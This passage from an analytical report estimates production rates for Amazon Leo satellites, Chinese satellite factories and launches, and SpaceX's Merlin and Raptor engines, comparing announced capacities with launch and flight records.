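An FCC deadline also affects Amazon's satellite production. The FCC required Amazon to have half the constellation, 1,616 satellites, in orbit by 30 July 2026. *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agency waived the deadline in June but took away Amazon's spectrum priority until March 2028. Satellites launched after the deadline must avoid interfering with Starlink in two frequency bands. According to Stanciuc, Amazon can regain priority from October 2027 if it proves that it has built the hardware and booked the launches. Amazon therefore has a reason to keep building satellites that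 have no rocket yet, and its production rate in 2026 and 2027 may reflect this rule as much as the plant or the market.

For its next generation of satellites, Amazon plans a 700,000-square-foot factory at the Port of Seattle that would "more than triple" its production capacity. If the baseline is Kirkland's 30 satellites a week, that would mean more than 90 a week, which is above Starlink's present rate. Amazon (2026) has also booked 120 more New Glenn flights, planned to start in 2029, which could carry over 5,000 satellites.

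### Doubling times from a standing start

Amazon's satellite production rose from one a month in spring 2025 to 27 a week in October 2026, a 117-fold increase in about 18 months, or nearly seven doublings. If that growth continued for another 18 months, the Kirkland factory would be making about 3,200 satellites a week.

| Starting rate | Final rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a month, spring 2025 | 27 a week, October 2026 | 2.6 months |
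| 2 a month, spring 2025 (hypothetical) | 27 a week, October 2026 | 3.1 months |
| 1 a week, first six months of production | 27 a week, October 2026 | about 4.3 months |
| 9 a week, average to March 2026 | 19 a week, average to October 2026 | about 8 months |

In the second row, one extra satellite a month at the start removes a whole doubling from the first row's result, though it would have made no practical difference to Amazon. The third row assumes that the first six months of production ended with the launch in April 2025. Because the starting rate is near zero, the doubling time depends mostly on the choice of early month.

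Doubling times also lengthen as the line approaches the rate it was designed for. Amazon had already paid for the building and tools, and its growth in 2025 and 2026 came from learning to use them. The stated plans of five satellites a day and 30 a week are equal if the plant works six days a week, so planned capacity has barely changed since 2024. Growing beyond that requires another factory. Kirkland went from an empty building to a stated capacity of 30 a week in 39 months. If Seattle takes as long and triples total capacity, the doubling time will be about two years. This estimate is rough, because a second plant may go faster than the first and the starting date is uncertain, but it is a far more useful guide to mature growth than the doubling time of 2.6 months.

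### Smaller makers

Other manufacturers tend to quote capacities and orders. The table gives some of the claimed rates by number and approximate mass, based on a five-day working week for rates quoted per day.

| Maker and satellite | Units per week | Mass of each | Metric tons per week | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet, Dove (2018) | 40 | 5 kg | 0.2 | capacity |
| Thales and Orbital, Iridium NEXT | 1.2 | 860 kg | 1.0 | peak deliveries planned |
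| Motorola, Iridium (1997–98) | 1.6 | 689 kg | 1.1 | production rate |
| Airbus and OneWeb, Florida | 10 | 150 kg | 1.5 | best rate |
| MDA, Telesat Lightspeed | 10 | 750 kg | 7.5 | capacity |
| Amazon Leo (October 2026) | 27 | 650 kg | 17.6 | production rate |

Planet, an American company that photographs the Earth, said it could build more satellites in a week than Amazon does now, but 40 of its Doves together weigh less than a third of one Leo satellite. A single Indian rocket carried 88 Doves in February 2017. MDA's figure of two satellites a day is the capacity of its plant near Montreal for an order of 198 from the Canadian operator Telesat. At that rate, the order would take 20 weeks.

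Several American makers depend mainly on military orders, which are even smaller. York Space Systems won an order for 42 communications satellites in early 2022, and the first 21 flew in September 2025. Rocket Lab, which also launches small rockets, has had orders for 17 satellites for Globalstar and 18 for a military network. Millennium Space Systems, a Boeing subsidiary, has an order for 12 missile-tracking satellites. These are order sizes rather than production rates, but a company with an order for 18 satellites has little need for a line that makes two a day.

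Standard designs can help with this problem because they let a maker combine several small orders. Apex, a Californian start-up, sells a standard bus from a catalogue and flew its first in March 2024. K2 Space is developing a much larger standard satellite because it expects big new rockets to make heavy satellites cheap to launch. The approach only works if customers accept the same bus, and military buyers in particular often want changes.

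Whether to make parts or buy them also depends on volume. In a Via Satellite feature (2021), Vytenis Buzas, head of the small-satellite maker NanoAvionics, expected constellation operators to leave manufacturing to specialists, much as airlines stopped adapting old military aircraft and bought from aircraft makers. So far the operators of the largest constellations, SpaceX and Amazon, have instead become the two biggest manufacturers, building their own satellites and many of the parts. Buzas may still be right about operators that need only a few dozen satellites. Buying parts makes the schedule depend on suppliers, and Thales counted choosing them among the decisive steps for Iridium NEXT.

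### Stop-start demand

A satellite line built to fill a constellation quickly will be too large once the constellation is complete. If the line can build the whole fleet in time B and each satellite lasts for time L, replacements use a fraction B/L of its capacity. Motorola's line built most of Iridium's fleet in about a year, and the satellites lasted around twenty years, so replacements would have used about 5% of its capacity. OneWeb's 612 Florida satellites would have taken 15 months to build at two a day, so with a working life of seven years, replacements would use about 18%.

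Amazon's first generation would take 108 weeks to build at 30 satellites a week. If the satellites last five years, maintaining the fleet will take about 12 a week, or 41% of Kirkland's capacity. Amazon's second generation would bring the constellation to more than 7,000 satellites. Maintaining that many at the same lifespan would take 27 a week, close to what Kirkland makes today. The Seattle factory will therefore be mostly surplus once the larger fleet is up, unless Amazon keeps expanding the constellation or the new satellites take much more work to build. Amazon plans a third generation and a separate system for mobile phones.

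A line just large enough to build replacements would avoid the surplus, but it would take a satellite's whole working life to fill the constellation, which the FCC's deadlines do not allow. Orders from other customers can use the spare capacity, as Airbus found in Florida, though there may not be enough of them. Alexandre Najjar, a consultant at Euroconsult, told Via Satellite (2023) that companies need a huge factory to win big constellation contracts, and that some had built one and never got the contract.

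## Chinese satellite factories: announced capacity and satellites delivered

In April 2026, China had 36 satellite factories in operation, with a combined capacity of 4,050 satellites a year, according to a count by the Chinese outlet Hello Space. SpaceX's Redmond plant runs at 3,640 a year. Another 19 Chinese factories, under construction or planned, would raise the country's total capacity to 7,360. SpaceNews' *China ramps up satellite production capacity amid constellation ambitions*, which reported the count, notes that China launched only 371 satellites in 2025.

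### Guowang and Qianfan

Two broadband constellations account for most of the planned demand. One is Guowang ("national network"), which belongs to China Satellite Network Group (SatNet), a company the central government founded in 2021 and owns directly. SatNet plans 12,992 satellites, some below 590 kilometres and the rest at 1,145 kilometres, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Launches 27 Internet Satellites as National Megaconstellation Reaches Polar Milestones* (2026).

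Qianfan ("thousand sails") belongs to Shanghai Spacesail Technologies, a company partly backed by the city government. Its first phase has 648 satellites, and its second brings the total to 1,296, enough for global coverage. A third phase of more than 15,000 would follow, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*两天18颗卫星入轨，千帆星座组网规模增至256颗*, 2026).

Both operators also face deadlines from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. An operator must bring its frequencies into use within seven years of filing for them. It then has two more years to put 10% of the constellation in orbit, five to reach half and seven to finish. An operator that falls short must shrink its filing. Ten percent of Guowang is about 1,300 satellites. *Xingwang Statistics*, from Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 249 SatNet satellites launched by 22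 November 2026, not counting test satellites. Guowang's milestones run into the 2030s, according to the tracking site Orbital Radar.

SatNet launched only 16 satellites in its first three and a half years, all for tests. Curcio (2026), in *Update on the China Satcom Market*, blames the slow start on the company's first managers, who came from state defence and aerospace firms and were used to having guaranteed contracts before they invested. In early 2025 the government brought in new managers, largely from telecommunications and state administration, and launches picked up within months.

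*China's Mega-Constellations Mega-Article*, an independent tracker by China in Space, lists goals of 900 Guowang satellites in 2027 and 3,600 a year from 2028, and of 324 Qianfan satellites in 2027 and 4,000 in 2028. Together the two constellations would need 7,600 satellites in 2028, close to the 7,360 a year that Hello Space expects from all 55 factories. China seems to be sizing its factories for the launches it plans at the end of the decade.

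### The factories

Genesat, a state-owned company that builds satellites for Qianfan, finished the first one at its Shanghai plant in December 2023. The South China Morning Post reported an expected capacity of 300 a year. At the unveiling, Genesat's general manager, Cao Jin, said the plant could produce a satellite every one and a half days, according to The Wire China. That is at most 243 a year, fewer than the reported 300. Genesat has since signed a contract for a second plant, costing 1.2 billion yuan. SatNews' *China’s Thousand Sails satellite plan at Phase 2* (2025) puts its annual capacity at 150 satellites of about a metric ton and 300 smaller ones.

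Geespace, a subsidiary of the carmaker Geely, began production in 2022 and can reportedly make 500 satellites a year, according to the research firm Exovera. An engineer at GalaxySpace, a private company with a plant in Jiangsu province, told China Daily (2026) that the company's capacity had settled at 100 to 150 medium-sized satellites a year. Blockport's *Beijing’s Satellite Town to Mass-Produce 500 Satellites a Year* reports that GalaxySpace also plans a factory in Beijing with a capacity of 500 a year, but Blockport is a weak source for such a claim.

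The largest announced plant is next to a launch site at Wenchang, in Hainan. In December 2024 Global Times reported that it would open in June 2025. A year later the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described it as "set to begin operation", with a capacity of 1,000 satellites a year. In April 2026 SpaceNews still listed Hainan's capacity as future capacity. By September ChinaTechNews' *China Accelerates Commercial Space Offensive with High-Density Launch Sorties and LEO Megaconstellations* (2026) described an equipped factory there but did not report how many satellites it had made.

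A smaller plant in Wuxi, near Shanghai, started up in 2026. It aims to finish one satellite a day and rolled out six on 13 June, according to the Belt and Road Portal's *"Space factory" mass produces satellites in east China* (2026).

| Factory | Announced capacity per year | Status | Satellites launched | Source for capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesat, Shanghai | 300 | first satellite December 2023 | about 30 a year | South China Morning Post |
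| Genesat, second plant | 450 | contract signed in 2025 | no figure | SatNews |
| Geespace, Taizhou | 500 | producing since 2022 | 34 in 2025 | Exovera |
| Jilin province, mainly Chang Guang | 400 | operating | 22 in 2025 | SpaceNews |
| GalaxySpace, Jiangsu | 100 to 150 | operating | no figure | China Daily |
| GalaxySpace, Beijing | 500 | planned | none | Blockport |
| Guoyu Starry Sky, Wuxi | about 365 (aim) | operating by June 2026 | no figure | Belt and Road Portal |
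| Wenchang, Hainan | 1,000 | due June 2025, still not open that December | no figure | CGTN |

Genesat's launch figure is an estimate. China in Space's *Qianfan Jumps Back Ahead of Guowang in Satellite Count* reports that a rocket carried 18 Qianfan satellites in June 2026, Genesat's fourth group under contract. If all four groups had 18, the company had 72 satellites in orbit 29 months after the plant opened, a tenth of its announced capacity. Geespace's 34 satellites in 2025, its best year so far, were 7% of capacity. Chang Guang, which makes Earth-observation satellites, is at about 6%. Its output fell from 27 the year before because its main constellation was largely complete.

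Older state institutes built most of the satellites China launched in 2025. The China Academy of Space Technology and its subsidiaries, together with the Shanghai Engineering Center for Microsatellites, built 201 of them (Curcio, 2026, *In 2025, China Launched Nearly 400 Satellites….but Who Built Them?*). The two groups had roughly doubled their output in a year.

### How much of the capacity reaches orbit

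| Satellites launched | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guowang | 10 | 126 | 113 (to 22 November) |
| Qianfan | 54 | 54 | at least 166 (to 3 November) |
| Both constellations | 64 | 180 | at least 279 |
| All Chinese communications satellites | 105 | 215 | no figure |
| All Chinese satellites | no figure | 371 | 345 (to late September) |

The Qianfan figure for 2026 is the official total of 256 satellites by mid-September plus the 18 launched on 3 November. Xinhua's *Chinese Lijian-2 rocket launches new group of satellites* (2026) reported the November launch. Any other Qianfan launch between those dates would raise the figure.

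The 2025 total of 371 satellites is 9% of the operating factories' claimed capacity of 4,050 a year. Jonathan's Space Pages counts 345 launched in 2026 by late September, an annual rate of roughly 465, or 11% of capacity. Hello Space counted the factories in April 2026, so some probably opened too late to contribute to the 2025 total, and that year's true share may be a little higher. There is no comparable capacity figure for 2024, when the two big constellations together launched just 64 satellites.

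Unit counts also overstate the factories' capacity, because they count small satellites the same as large ones. A Qianfan satellite weighs 267 kilograms and a Guowang satellite weighs between 695 and 1,000, according to China in Space's *Can China's Mega-Constellations Deploy Their Satellites Faster?*. The 180 satellites launched in 2025 therefore weighed between 100 and 140 metric tons in total, while Redmond produces roughly 2,090 tons a year.

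### Rockets and engines

Until 2026, every launch of these satellites used up a complete rocket. The Long March 5B, the largest, carries 10 Guowang satellites. The Long March 8A and 12 carry nine, and the Long March 6A carries five, though the 6A can carry 18 of the lighter Qianfan satellites. Launching 4,050 satellites a year would take 450 rockets at nine satellites each, or 225 at 18 each. China flew 92 missions of all kinds in 2025, 35% more than in 2024, according to GMT8 Press.

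Growth has since slowed a little. ChinaTechNews' *China Prepares Massive Rocket Launch Surge as Commercial Space Sector Accelerates* (2026) gives 44 launches and 223 satellites for the first half of 2026, or about five satellites per launch, compared with about 26 on Starlink flights. ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026) gives 70 launches by the end of September, up 19% on the year before. The article credits all 70 to the commercial sector, but they must be the national total, because China's space agency counted only 50 commercial launches in all of 2025 (Yicai Global, 2026).

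The rockets' serial numbers give a rough production estimate of about seven Long March 6As a year. The Long March 6As that China in Space identifies on Qianfan flights were numbers 21, 20, 22, 6 and 25, in order of launch. The formula that Allied statisticians used to estimate German tank production gives 25 + 25/5 − 1, or 29 rockets, between the type's first flight in March 2022 and June 2026. This estimate deserves little weight because number 6 flew after number 22, which suggests that the maker assigns numbers when it plans a mission rather than when it finishes a rocket.

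Engine production is even harder to trace. LandSpace, a private company, builds the Zhuque-2E, a methane-fueled rocket with four engines on its first stage and one on its second. The third Zhuque-2E failed in August 2025. The seventh flew in September 2026 with 10 Qianfan satellites, according to Yicai Global's *LandSpace Launches 10 Satellites for China's Starlink-Like Project* (2026). If LandSpace numbers its rockets in sequence, four more, with 20 engines in total, followed the failure in 13 months. The company also makes engines for tests and for its larger Zhuque-3, so 20 is a minimum for flight hardware and doesn't show how many engines its plant could produce.

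Reusing boosters would let a given number of engines launch many more satellites. ChinaTechNews reported that in 2026 a crew recovered a Long March 10B booster with a net at sea, the first recovery of this kind for any rocket. SpaceX's experience suggests that flying the same booster again quickly and cheaply is harder than recovering it, and a single recovery gives no evidence on whether China can do so.

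### Why so few satellites fly

A shortage of rockets held back Qianfan in 2025. Curcio writes that Spacesail invited bids for launches several times that year but cancelled because too few companies bid, while SatNet took most of the suitable rockets. Launches were also expensive, at about 150,000 yuan a kilogram according to an executive at a satellite maker in Yicai Global's *China’s Commercial Space Industry Is Facing Bottlenecks, Insiders Say*, who said a launch could cost more than the satellite. At that price, launching one Qianfan satellite costs about 40 million yuan, or $5.6 million.

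The 2026 figures also fit this explanation. The two constellations launched at least 55% more satellites in under eleven months than in all of 2025, but most of the increase came from the light Qianfan satellites. The total mass launched rose by 12% to 20%, about as much as the number of launches nationwide. The number of Qianfan satellites launched tripled while the number of Guowang satellites stayed roughly level, as one would expect if the two constellations shared a limited supply of rockets.

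A shortage of rockets does not fully explain the gap between announced capacity and deliveries, though. Geespace had three launches in seven weeks in 2025 and nearly completed its 72-satellite first phase. A factory that could make 500 satellites a year would build all 72 in less than eight weeks. Geespace lacks enough demand to keep such a line busy, since even its second phase adds only 264 satellites.

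Faults in the satellites also delayed Qianfan. According to Jonathan's Space Pages, 16 of the 18 satellites in its second group, launched in October 2024, failed. NewSpace Index's *Genesat (Qianfan, G60, Thousand Sails)* lists Genesat as the builder of that group and the microsatellite centre as the builder of the first and third. Only three of the centre's 36 satellites failed. Curcio attributes the trouble in the early groups to thrusters. China in Space reports that Spacesail halted missions it was preparing and sent satellites back to their factories for repair, which contributed to a seven-month gap between launches in 2025. A new line had produced satellites before the design was ready, and the plant's capacity was of no use until engineers fixed the design. The repairs seem to have worked, as none of the 131 satellites launched between April and July 2026 had failed by 1 August.

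Spacesail was also short of money. It raised about $1 billion in early 2024 but spent most of 2025 trying to close its next funding round. It probably could not have paid Genesat for 300 satellites a year, and it had no means of launching that many.

Factories may plausibly have overstated their capacity in order to attract local subsidies. SpaceNews describes strong support from local and regional governments, and one of Hello Space's three categories covers factories driven by regional development, including a base in Jinan that a steel company controls. Genesat announced its second plant at a conference to promote investment in Shanghai. A local government that has paid for a factory has a strong incentive to publicise a large number, and penalties for missing it are unlikely. But nobody has published the terms of the subsidies, so it isn't clear whether they depend on announced capacity.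 An official might also quote 1,000 satellites a year simply because the engineers designed the building for that many.

Stockpiles can explain only a small part of the gap. If the factories had run at full capacity in 2025, about 3,700 unlaunched satellites would have piled up that year, six times as many as Amazon has in storage. Qianfan probably built up a modest stock during its pause. It launched 92 satellites between 7 April and early June 2026, about ten a week, and then only 56 more by mid-September, or four a week. This slowdown would fit Spacesail using up stored satellites and then depending on new ones, but it would also fit a shortage of rockets in the summer.

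### What outsiders can check

Launch counts are reliable. China's space agency reported 311 commercial satellites in 2025, which it said were 84% of the country's satellites launched that year. That implies a national total of 370, one fewer than Jonathan McDowell's independent count. Tracking also shows whether satellites climb to their working orbits, which is how outsiders learned of Qianfan's failures.

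Individual announcements are less reliable. The Space Review found that China had given the wrong number of satellites for three of four Guowang test launches in 2023. Official reports now often omit the number. Xinhua's *China launches new internet satellite group* (2026) calls the payload of 20 November the "30th group", and the figure of nine satellites comes from McDowell's list. Secondary reports add further errors. A ChinaTechNews headline in October 2026 reported 27 satellites for the 27th group, which also had nine.

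Factory output is mostly undisclosed. Neither SatNet nor Spacesail publishes anything like SpaceX's registration statement, and outsiders have to infer even the mass of a Guowang satellite from the rockets that carry it. LandSpace's planned share offering may eventually provide audited figures for one rocket maker. CircleID notes that LandSpace also owns 48% of Hongqing Technology, which plans a 10,000-satellite constellation called Honghu-3 but had not launched any of the satellites by April 2026.

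### How quickly the gap could close

China could increase its output sharply without building many more factories. Even if only a quarter of the announced capacity of the operating plants is real, they could make about 1,000 satellites a year, nearly three times what the country launched in 2025. The companies behind them can also draw on much larger industries, and Geely already has experience running production lines. SatNet can buy from several makers at once. In 2025, two private companies, GalaxySpace and MinoSpace, built some of its satellites alongside the state institutes.

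Launch capacity is also improving. Between mid-September and early November 2026, three commercial rockets, the Zhuque-2E, Gravity-1 and Lijian-2, carried Qianfan satellites. Two commercial launch pads in Hainan can together support 32 flights a year, according to a brokerage cited by China Daily. At 18 satellites per flight, that is enough for 576 Qianfan satellites a year. LandSpace's Zhuque-3 can lift about 21 metric tons if its booster isn't recovered, enough by weight alone for more than 70 satellites. *A Match Made Under Heaven*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that progress with reusable rockets could let China deploy its constellations rapidly.

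So far, however, both constellations have repeatedly missed their targets. The Shanghai district that hosts Genesat expected at least 108 Qianfan satellites in orbit by 2024, but only 54 were launched. Spacesail then aimed for about 600 by the end of 2025 but had launched only 108 by then. It is more likely to meet its latest goal, a total of 324 by the end of 2026, because it had reached at least 274 by early November. SatNet aimed to launch 310 satellites this year but had launched only 113 with less than six weeks left.

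The two constellations together added 64 satellites in 2024 and 180 in 2025, a doubling time of eight months, but Guowang had barely started in 2024. Scaling the 2026 figures to a full year gives about 324 satellites and a doubling time of 14 months. If the yearly number kept doubling at that pace, it would take nearly four more years to match the roughly 3,100 Starlink satellites that SpaceX launched in 2025. The two constellations plan 1,224 satellites for 2027, almost four times the 2026 rate.

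## Merlin and Raptor engine production at SpaceX

A shortage of rockets holds back both Amazon's satellite constellation and the Chinese ones, and engines are among the slowest parts of a rocket to make. SpaceX has two engines in serial production, the kerosene-burning Merlin, which powers the Falcon 9, and the methane-burning Raptor, which powers Starship and has nearly three times the thrust. Each new Starship needs 39 Raptors (33 on the booster and six on the upper stage), almost four times as many engines as a Falcon 9.

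### What makes an engine slow to build

Most of the difficulty comes from pressure and heat. Potter (2026), in *How SpaceX Streamlined the Raptor Engine*, explains that propellant must enter the combustion chamber at a higher pressure than the burning gas inside, or the gas would flow back up the pipes. Tanks strong enough to hold propellant at that pressure would be far too heavy, so almost every engine that lifts a rocket to orbit has a turbopump, a turbine-driven pump that raises the pressure just before the chamber.

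A turbopump's turbine and pump usually share a shaft, with hot gas at one end and very cold liquid at the other. The gaps between moving and fixed parts are a fraction of a millimetre, so machinists must cut the parts precisely and balance the shaft before it runs at full speed. One of Raptor's two turbopumps has a turbine that runs on hot, oxygen-rich gas, which attacks most metals and so limits the choice of alloys.

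The gas in the combustion chamber is hot enough to melt the chamber wall. Engineers cool the wall by sending propellant through narrow channels inside it before the propellant burns, a method called regenerative cooling. Factories typically cut these channels into a copper alloy liner and then bond a strong outer jacket over them. The wall can burn through if even one channel is blocked, and a leaking joint can start a fire.

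Pump housings and the larger pipe fittings often begin as castings. A foundry needs tooling for each shape, and an internal flaw may not show up until an X-ray weeks after the pour. Welders then join the castings, pipes and chamber, and inspectors check the welds. 3D printing a metal part avoids the tooling and lets engineers change the design quickly, but each printer works slowly. In July 2022, Everyday Astronaut (2022) reported that SpaceX was removing as much 3D printing from Raptor as it could because printing was expensive, slow and hard to scale.

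Merlin is easier to build because it mixes its propellants with a pintle injector, a single central post, while many engines use a plate with hundreds of small holes. According to Space Odyssey Hub, an explainer site, the engine that lowered Apollo astronauts to the Moon used the same type of injector.

### From Hawthorne to McGregor

SpaceX makes both engines at its plant in Hawthorne, California, and tests them at McGregor, Texas, which has 15 test stands. Time on the stands has to be divided among qualification tests to show that a design works, acceptance tests of each new engine, and post-flight tests of returned engines.

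New engines travel by road from Hawthorne to McGregor, where a crew bolts each one to a stand and connects propellant lines and sensors. *Raptor 3 testing ramps up at SpaceX McGregor* (Alcantarilla Romera, 2025) describes tests at the site ranging from a brief ignition to a burn as long as the one in flight. Vacuum Merlins are fired without their large nozzle extension, which works properly only in thin air or a vacuum. After acceptance, Merlins return to Hawthorne, where SpaceX builds the Falcon stages, while Raptors go 444 miles south to Starbase, the Starship factory and launch site.

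Testing can limit output as much as machining can. At four engines a day, the stands would have to run an acceptance test every six hours, in addition to their other work. A failure also takes up stand time. NASASpaceflight, a news site whose photographers watch McGregor, reported that a Raptor 3 shut down explosively after 40 seconds in September 2025, and the stand was not used again that week.

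The same observers can count firings, but these are a poor guide to production because one engine can fire many times. They saw 24 Raptor firings in one week of August 2025, and eight Raptor and 12 Merlin tests in a week of September. Counting each Raptor firing as a new engine would give a production rate of more than three a day in August and about one a day in September. Many of the firings were development tests. In September, for example, one Raptor 3 burned for 354 seconds, nearly as long as any flight requires, as SpaceX prepared to qualify the design.

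### Merlin

Launches give a lower limit on Merlin production, since each flight uses a new vacuum engine and each new booster has nine engines. The table applies this rule to the public launch record, including Falcon Heavy, which has three boosters. It counts engines in the year they first flew and leaves out spares, test engines and rockets lost on the ground.

| Year | Launches | New boosters | New Merlins needed |
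|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 2017 | 18 | 13 | 135 |
| 2018 | 21 | 10 | 111 |
| 2019 | 13 | 7 | 76 |
| 2020 | 25 | 5 | 70 |
| 2021 | 31 | 2 | 49 |
| 2025 | 165 | 4 to 7 (estimate) | 202 to 224 |

SpaceX first reflew a booster in 2017. In 2021 it launched 72% more often than in 2017 but needed 64% fewer new engines. The Hawthorne line had supplied at least 135 engines for the 2017 flights, so its 2021 output was probably a poor measure of its capacity.

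Demand then recovered because SpaceX launched far more often. Each launch uses one new vacuum engine, so SpaceX needed 61 in 2022, 96 in 2023 and 134 in 2024. The 2025 estimate for all engines depends on how many flights each booster makes. If a booster makes n flights, a Falcon 9 launch uses 1 + 9/n new engines on average. SpaceX has qualified its boosters for 40 flights but assumes 25 in its accounts, which gives 1.2 to 1.4 new engines per launch, or about four a week at the 2025 launch rate.

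That is more Merlins than in 2017, but vacuum engines probably made up between 74% and 82% of new engines in 2025, up from 13% in 2017. Each booster has nine engines, while the upper stage has a single vacuum engine, which SpaceX discards after each flight.

Reuse has greatly reduced the number of Merlin engines SpaceX has had to build. By the end of March 2026, about 80 of roughly 620 Falcon 9 launches had used a new booster. All the Falcon 9 launches together needed about 1,340 new Merlins, and Falcon Heavy needed around 160 more. Without reuse, the same launches would have needed about 6,500.

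### What people have said about Raptor's production rate

SpaceX first test-fired a Raptor in 2016 and finished its 100th in July 2021. That month Musk said the company would soon start building a second Raptor factory, at McGregor, for volume production of two to four engines a day, according to Tesla Oracle's *SpaceX celebrates the build of its 100th Starship Raptor engine* (2021). Hawthorne would keep making the vacuum version and experimental designs. The site descriptions in SpaceX's 2026 registration statement place Raptor manufacturing at Hawthorne and mention only testing at McGregor, so it isn't clear whether the second factory ever took over most of the work.

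Later in 2021, Musk said SpaceX was completing almost one Raptor every 48 hours, according to Teslarati, a news site that follows his companies. The site guessed that Raptor had overtaken Merlin as SpaceX's most-produced engine. Musk's figure equals about 180 Raptors a year, compared with an estimated 49 Merlins for 2021, which supports the guess.

In late 2022 Mark Kirasich, a NASA official, told the agency's advisory council that SpaceX was making seven Raptors a week. Interesting Engineering's *SpaceX is building one next gen Raptor engine every day* repeated the figure. NASA was paying SpaceX to develop a version of Starship to land astronauts on the Moon, so Kirasich was better informed than most outsiders. But he was describing a supplier's progress, and his figure may have come from a good week or been a rate the company said it could reach.

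| Date | Figure | Equivalent per year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2 to 4 a day | 730 to 1,460 | target |
| Later in 2021 | almost 1 every 48 hours | 180 | run rate, from Musk |
| Late 2022 | 7 a week | 365 | run rate, from a NASA official |

The two run rates imply that output doubled in about a year. If it had kept doubling at that pace, SpaceX would now be making 16 Raptors a day.

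### Checking the rates against engines built

Counts of engines built give a much lower rate. Wccftech's *SpaceX Has Built Nearly 400 Starship Raptor Rocket Engines* appeared shortly before the first full Starship flight, in April 2023. By then SpaceX had built about 300 engines in the 21 months since its 100th, or one every two days. That matches Musk's rate for 2021 but makes it unlikely that SpaceX sustained the higher one. If it had made one every two days until late October 2022 and one a day after that, the total would have been about 500. Output may have dipped early in 2022, when the company switched from Raptor 1 to Raptor 2, and then risen to one a day for a while.

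*Inside SpaceX's Starship Factory*, an undated post on the blog of the vendor Basenor, gives the next total, more than 600 engines. The source is weak, but the number fits the flight record. The post also gives a count of more than three dozen Starships, and workers were finishing Ship 39 in September 2025, so the total probably dates from around that autumn. In that case SpaceX built a little over 200 engines in 30 months, or one every four to five days. At one a day, it would have built more than 900 in that time.

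Growth in the total number of Raptors built slowed accordingly. The total doubled about every ten months between July 2021 and April 2023, then grew over the next two and a half years at a rate that would double it in about four years.

Flight counts provide another check on the production rate. At one engine a day, SpaceX would have built about 1,340 engines from November 2022 to the end of June 2026. Starship flew 12 times in that period, with 39 engine positions per flight, or 468 in total. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reported that it had flown 15 times by mid-November, which brings the total to 585.

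Some of those engines flew twice. Boyle (2026) reports in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* that SpaceX had caught a booster on three flights before the 15th. Each catch allows at most 33 engines to fly once more, so the 15 flights used at least 486 new Raptors. On the 15th flight, the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico, but the launch tower caught the upper stage, the first that SpaceX had recovered this way, so its six engines may fly again.

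Unless the count is badly wrong, SpaceX did not sustain production of one Raptor a day. It had built roughly 600 by late 2025, and that rate would have produced about 1,300. Scrapped and stockpiled engines cannot explain the shortfall, because a count of engines built includes both.

SpaceX built more Raptors than it flew because it scrapped or stored some of them. The 11 Starship flights up to October 2025 used between 330 and 429 new engines. Most of the other Raptors were probably Raptor 1s. Teslarati reported that serial numbers had reached the 150s in 2021, and none of those early engines flew on a full Starship. Others failed or wore out on the test stand.

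SpaceX also seems to have used engines it had built earlier. The ten flights after the first used at least 291 new engines, but the company made only a little over 200 in that period, so it must have had many Raptor 2s in storage by early 2023. With those engines in storage and a simpler model on the way, it had good reason to slow production.

Even the 2021 rate of one engine every 48 hours would have been enough for every Starship launch so far, without any reuse. The 14 flights after the first took place over 1,303 days and had 546 engine positions, and that rate would have supplied 651 engines. The claim of one a day may therefore have been true for some weeks or months in 2022, and SpaceX may have stopped building at that rate because it had no use for the engines. The record can't show whether the plant could have sustained it.

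### Raptor 3

Raptor 3 looks much simpler than earlier versions. A former SpaceX manager told Aviation Week's *The Algorithm* that an earlier Raptor had so much attached to it that it looked "like a Christmas tree". When SpaceX published a picture of Raptor 3 in August 2024, Tory Bruno, then head of the rival launch company ULA, accused SpaceX of showing a partly assembled engine. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, replied with a photograph of the engine firing.

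SpaceX moved many of the small pipes and wires inside the engine's walls and merged separate parts into single pieces. Cooling channels now protect areas that used to need a heat shield, so SpaceX removed the shield and the fire suppression system that went with it. Xataka On's *SpaceX Is Already Testing a New Engine for Starship* puts the weight of each version, including the hardware it requires on the rocket, at about 3,630 kilograms for Raptor 1, 2,920 for Raptor 2 and 1,720 for Raptor 3. Thrust rose by about 35% between the first version and the third.

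Fewer parts should mean fewer castings to order, fewer joints to weld and check for leaks, and less assembly time. Tesla Oracle's *Raptor 3 Starship engine is lighter, less complicated yet more powerful* (2024) predicted that the change would speed up the production ramp, though this was the site's own inference. However, a flaw in a channel inside a wall may mean scrapping a large, expensive piece, whereas workers can see and replace an external pipe.

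The design also appears to return to 3D printing, which SpaceX had earlier moved away from. TCT Magazine's *SpaceX simplifies Raptor engine* links the merged parts to 3D printing and quotes Musk's claim that SpaceX has some of the world's most advanced metal printing technology. This may be consistent with the earlier policy, because the labour saved can outweigh the slowness of printing when one printed piece replaces dozens of parts, but not when the part is a bracket that a machine shop could cut in an hour. The number of printers would then limit output, and SpaceX could raise that limit by buying or building more.

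Outsiders still have little direct evidence of how fast SpaceX builds Raptor 3 engines. SpaceX's registration statement gives no engine output figure in its entries for Hawthorne and McGregor. It lists "scaling production of Starship vehicles and Raptor engines" among the steps still needed to reach the company's planned launch rate. Estimating the production rate from serial numbers is also harder than before, because SpaceX restarted the numbering at 1 for Raptor 3.

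The 2026 flights give a rough lower limit on Raptor 3 production. The engine first flew in May, on the 12th Starship flight, and the four flights up to November used 156 engines. All were new, because the three boosters SpaceX caught in 2024 and 2025 had older engines. Raptor 3 had not entered full production in September 2025. If SpaceX built nearly all 156 after that, it averaged at least one every 2.7 days over 14 months, or about 130 a year. The true figure is higher, because the company also needs engines for testing and for its next vehicles.

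SpaceX has recently used engines faster. The 14th and 15th flights were 46 days apart, so it used 39 engines at a rate of 0.85 a day. A stockpile could have covered one such interval, but if SpaceX keeps launching new boosters that often through the winter, it will have to build close to one engine a day, the rate Kirasich reported four years ago. Catching and reflying boosters would reduce the number of new engines needed, as reuse did for Merlin.

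### RS-25 and BE-4

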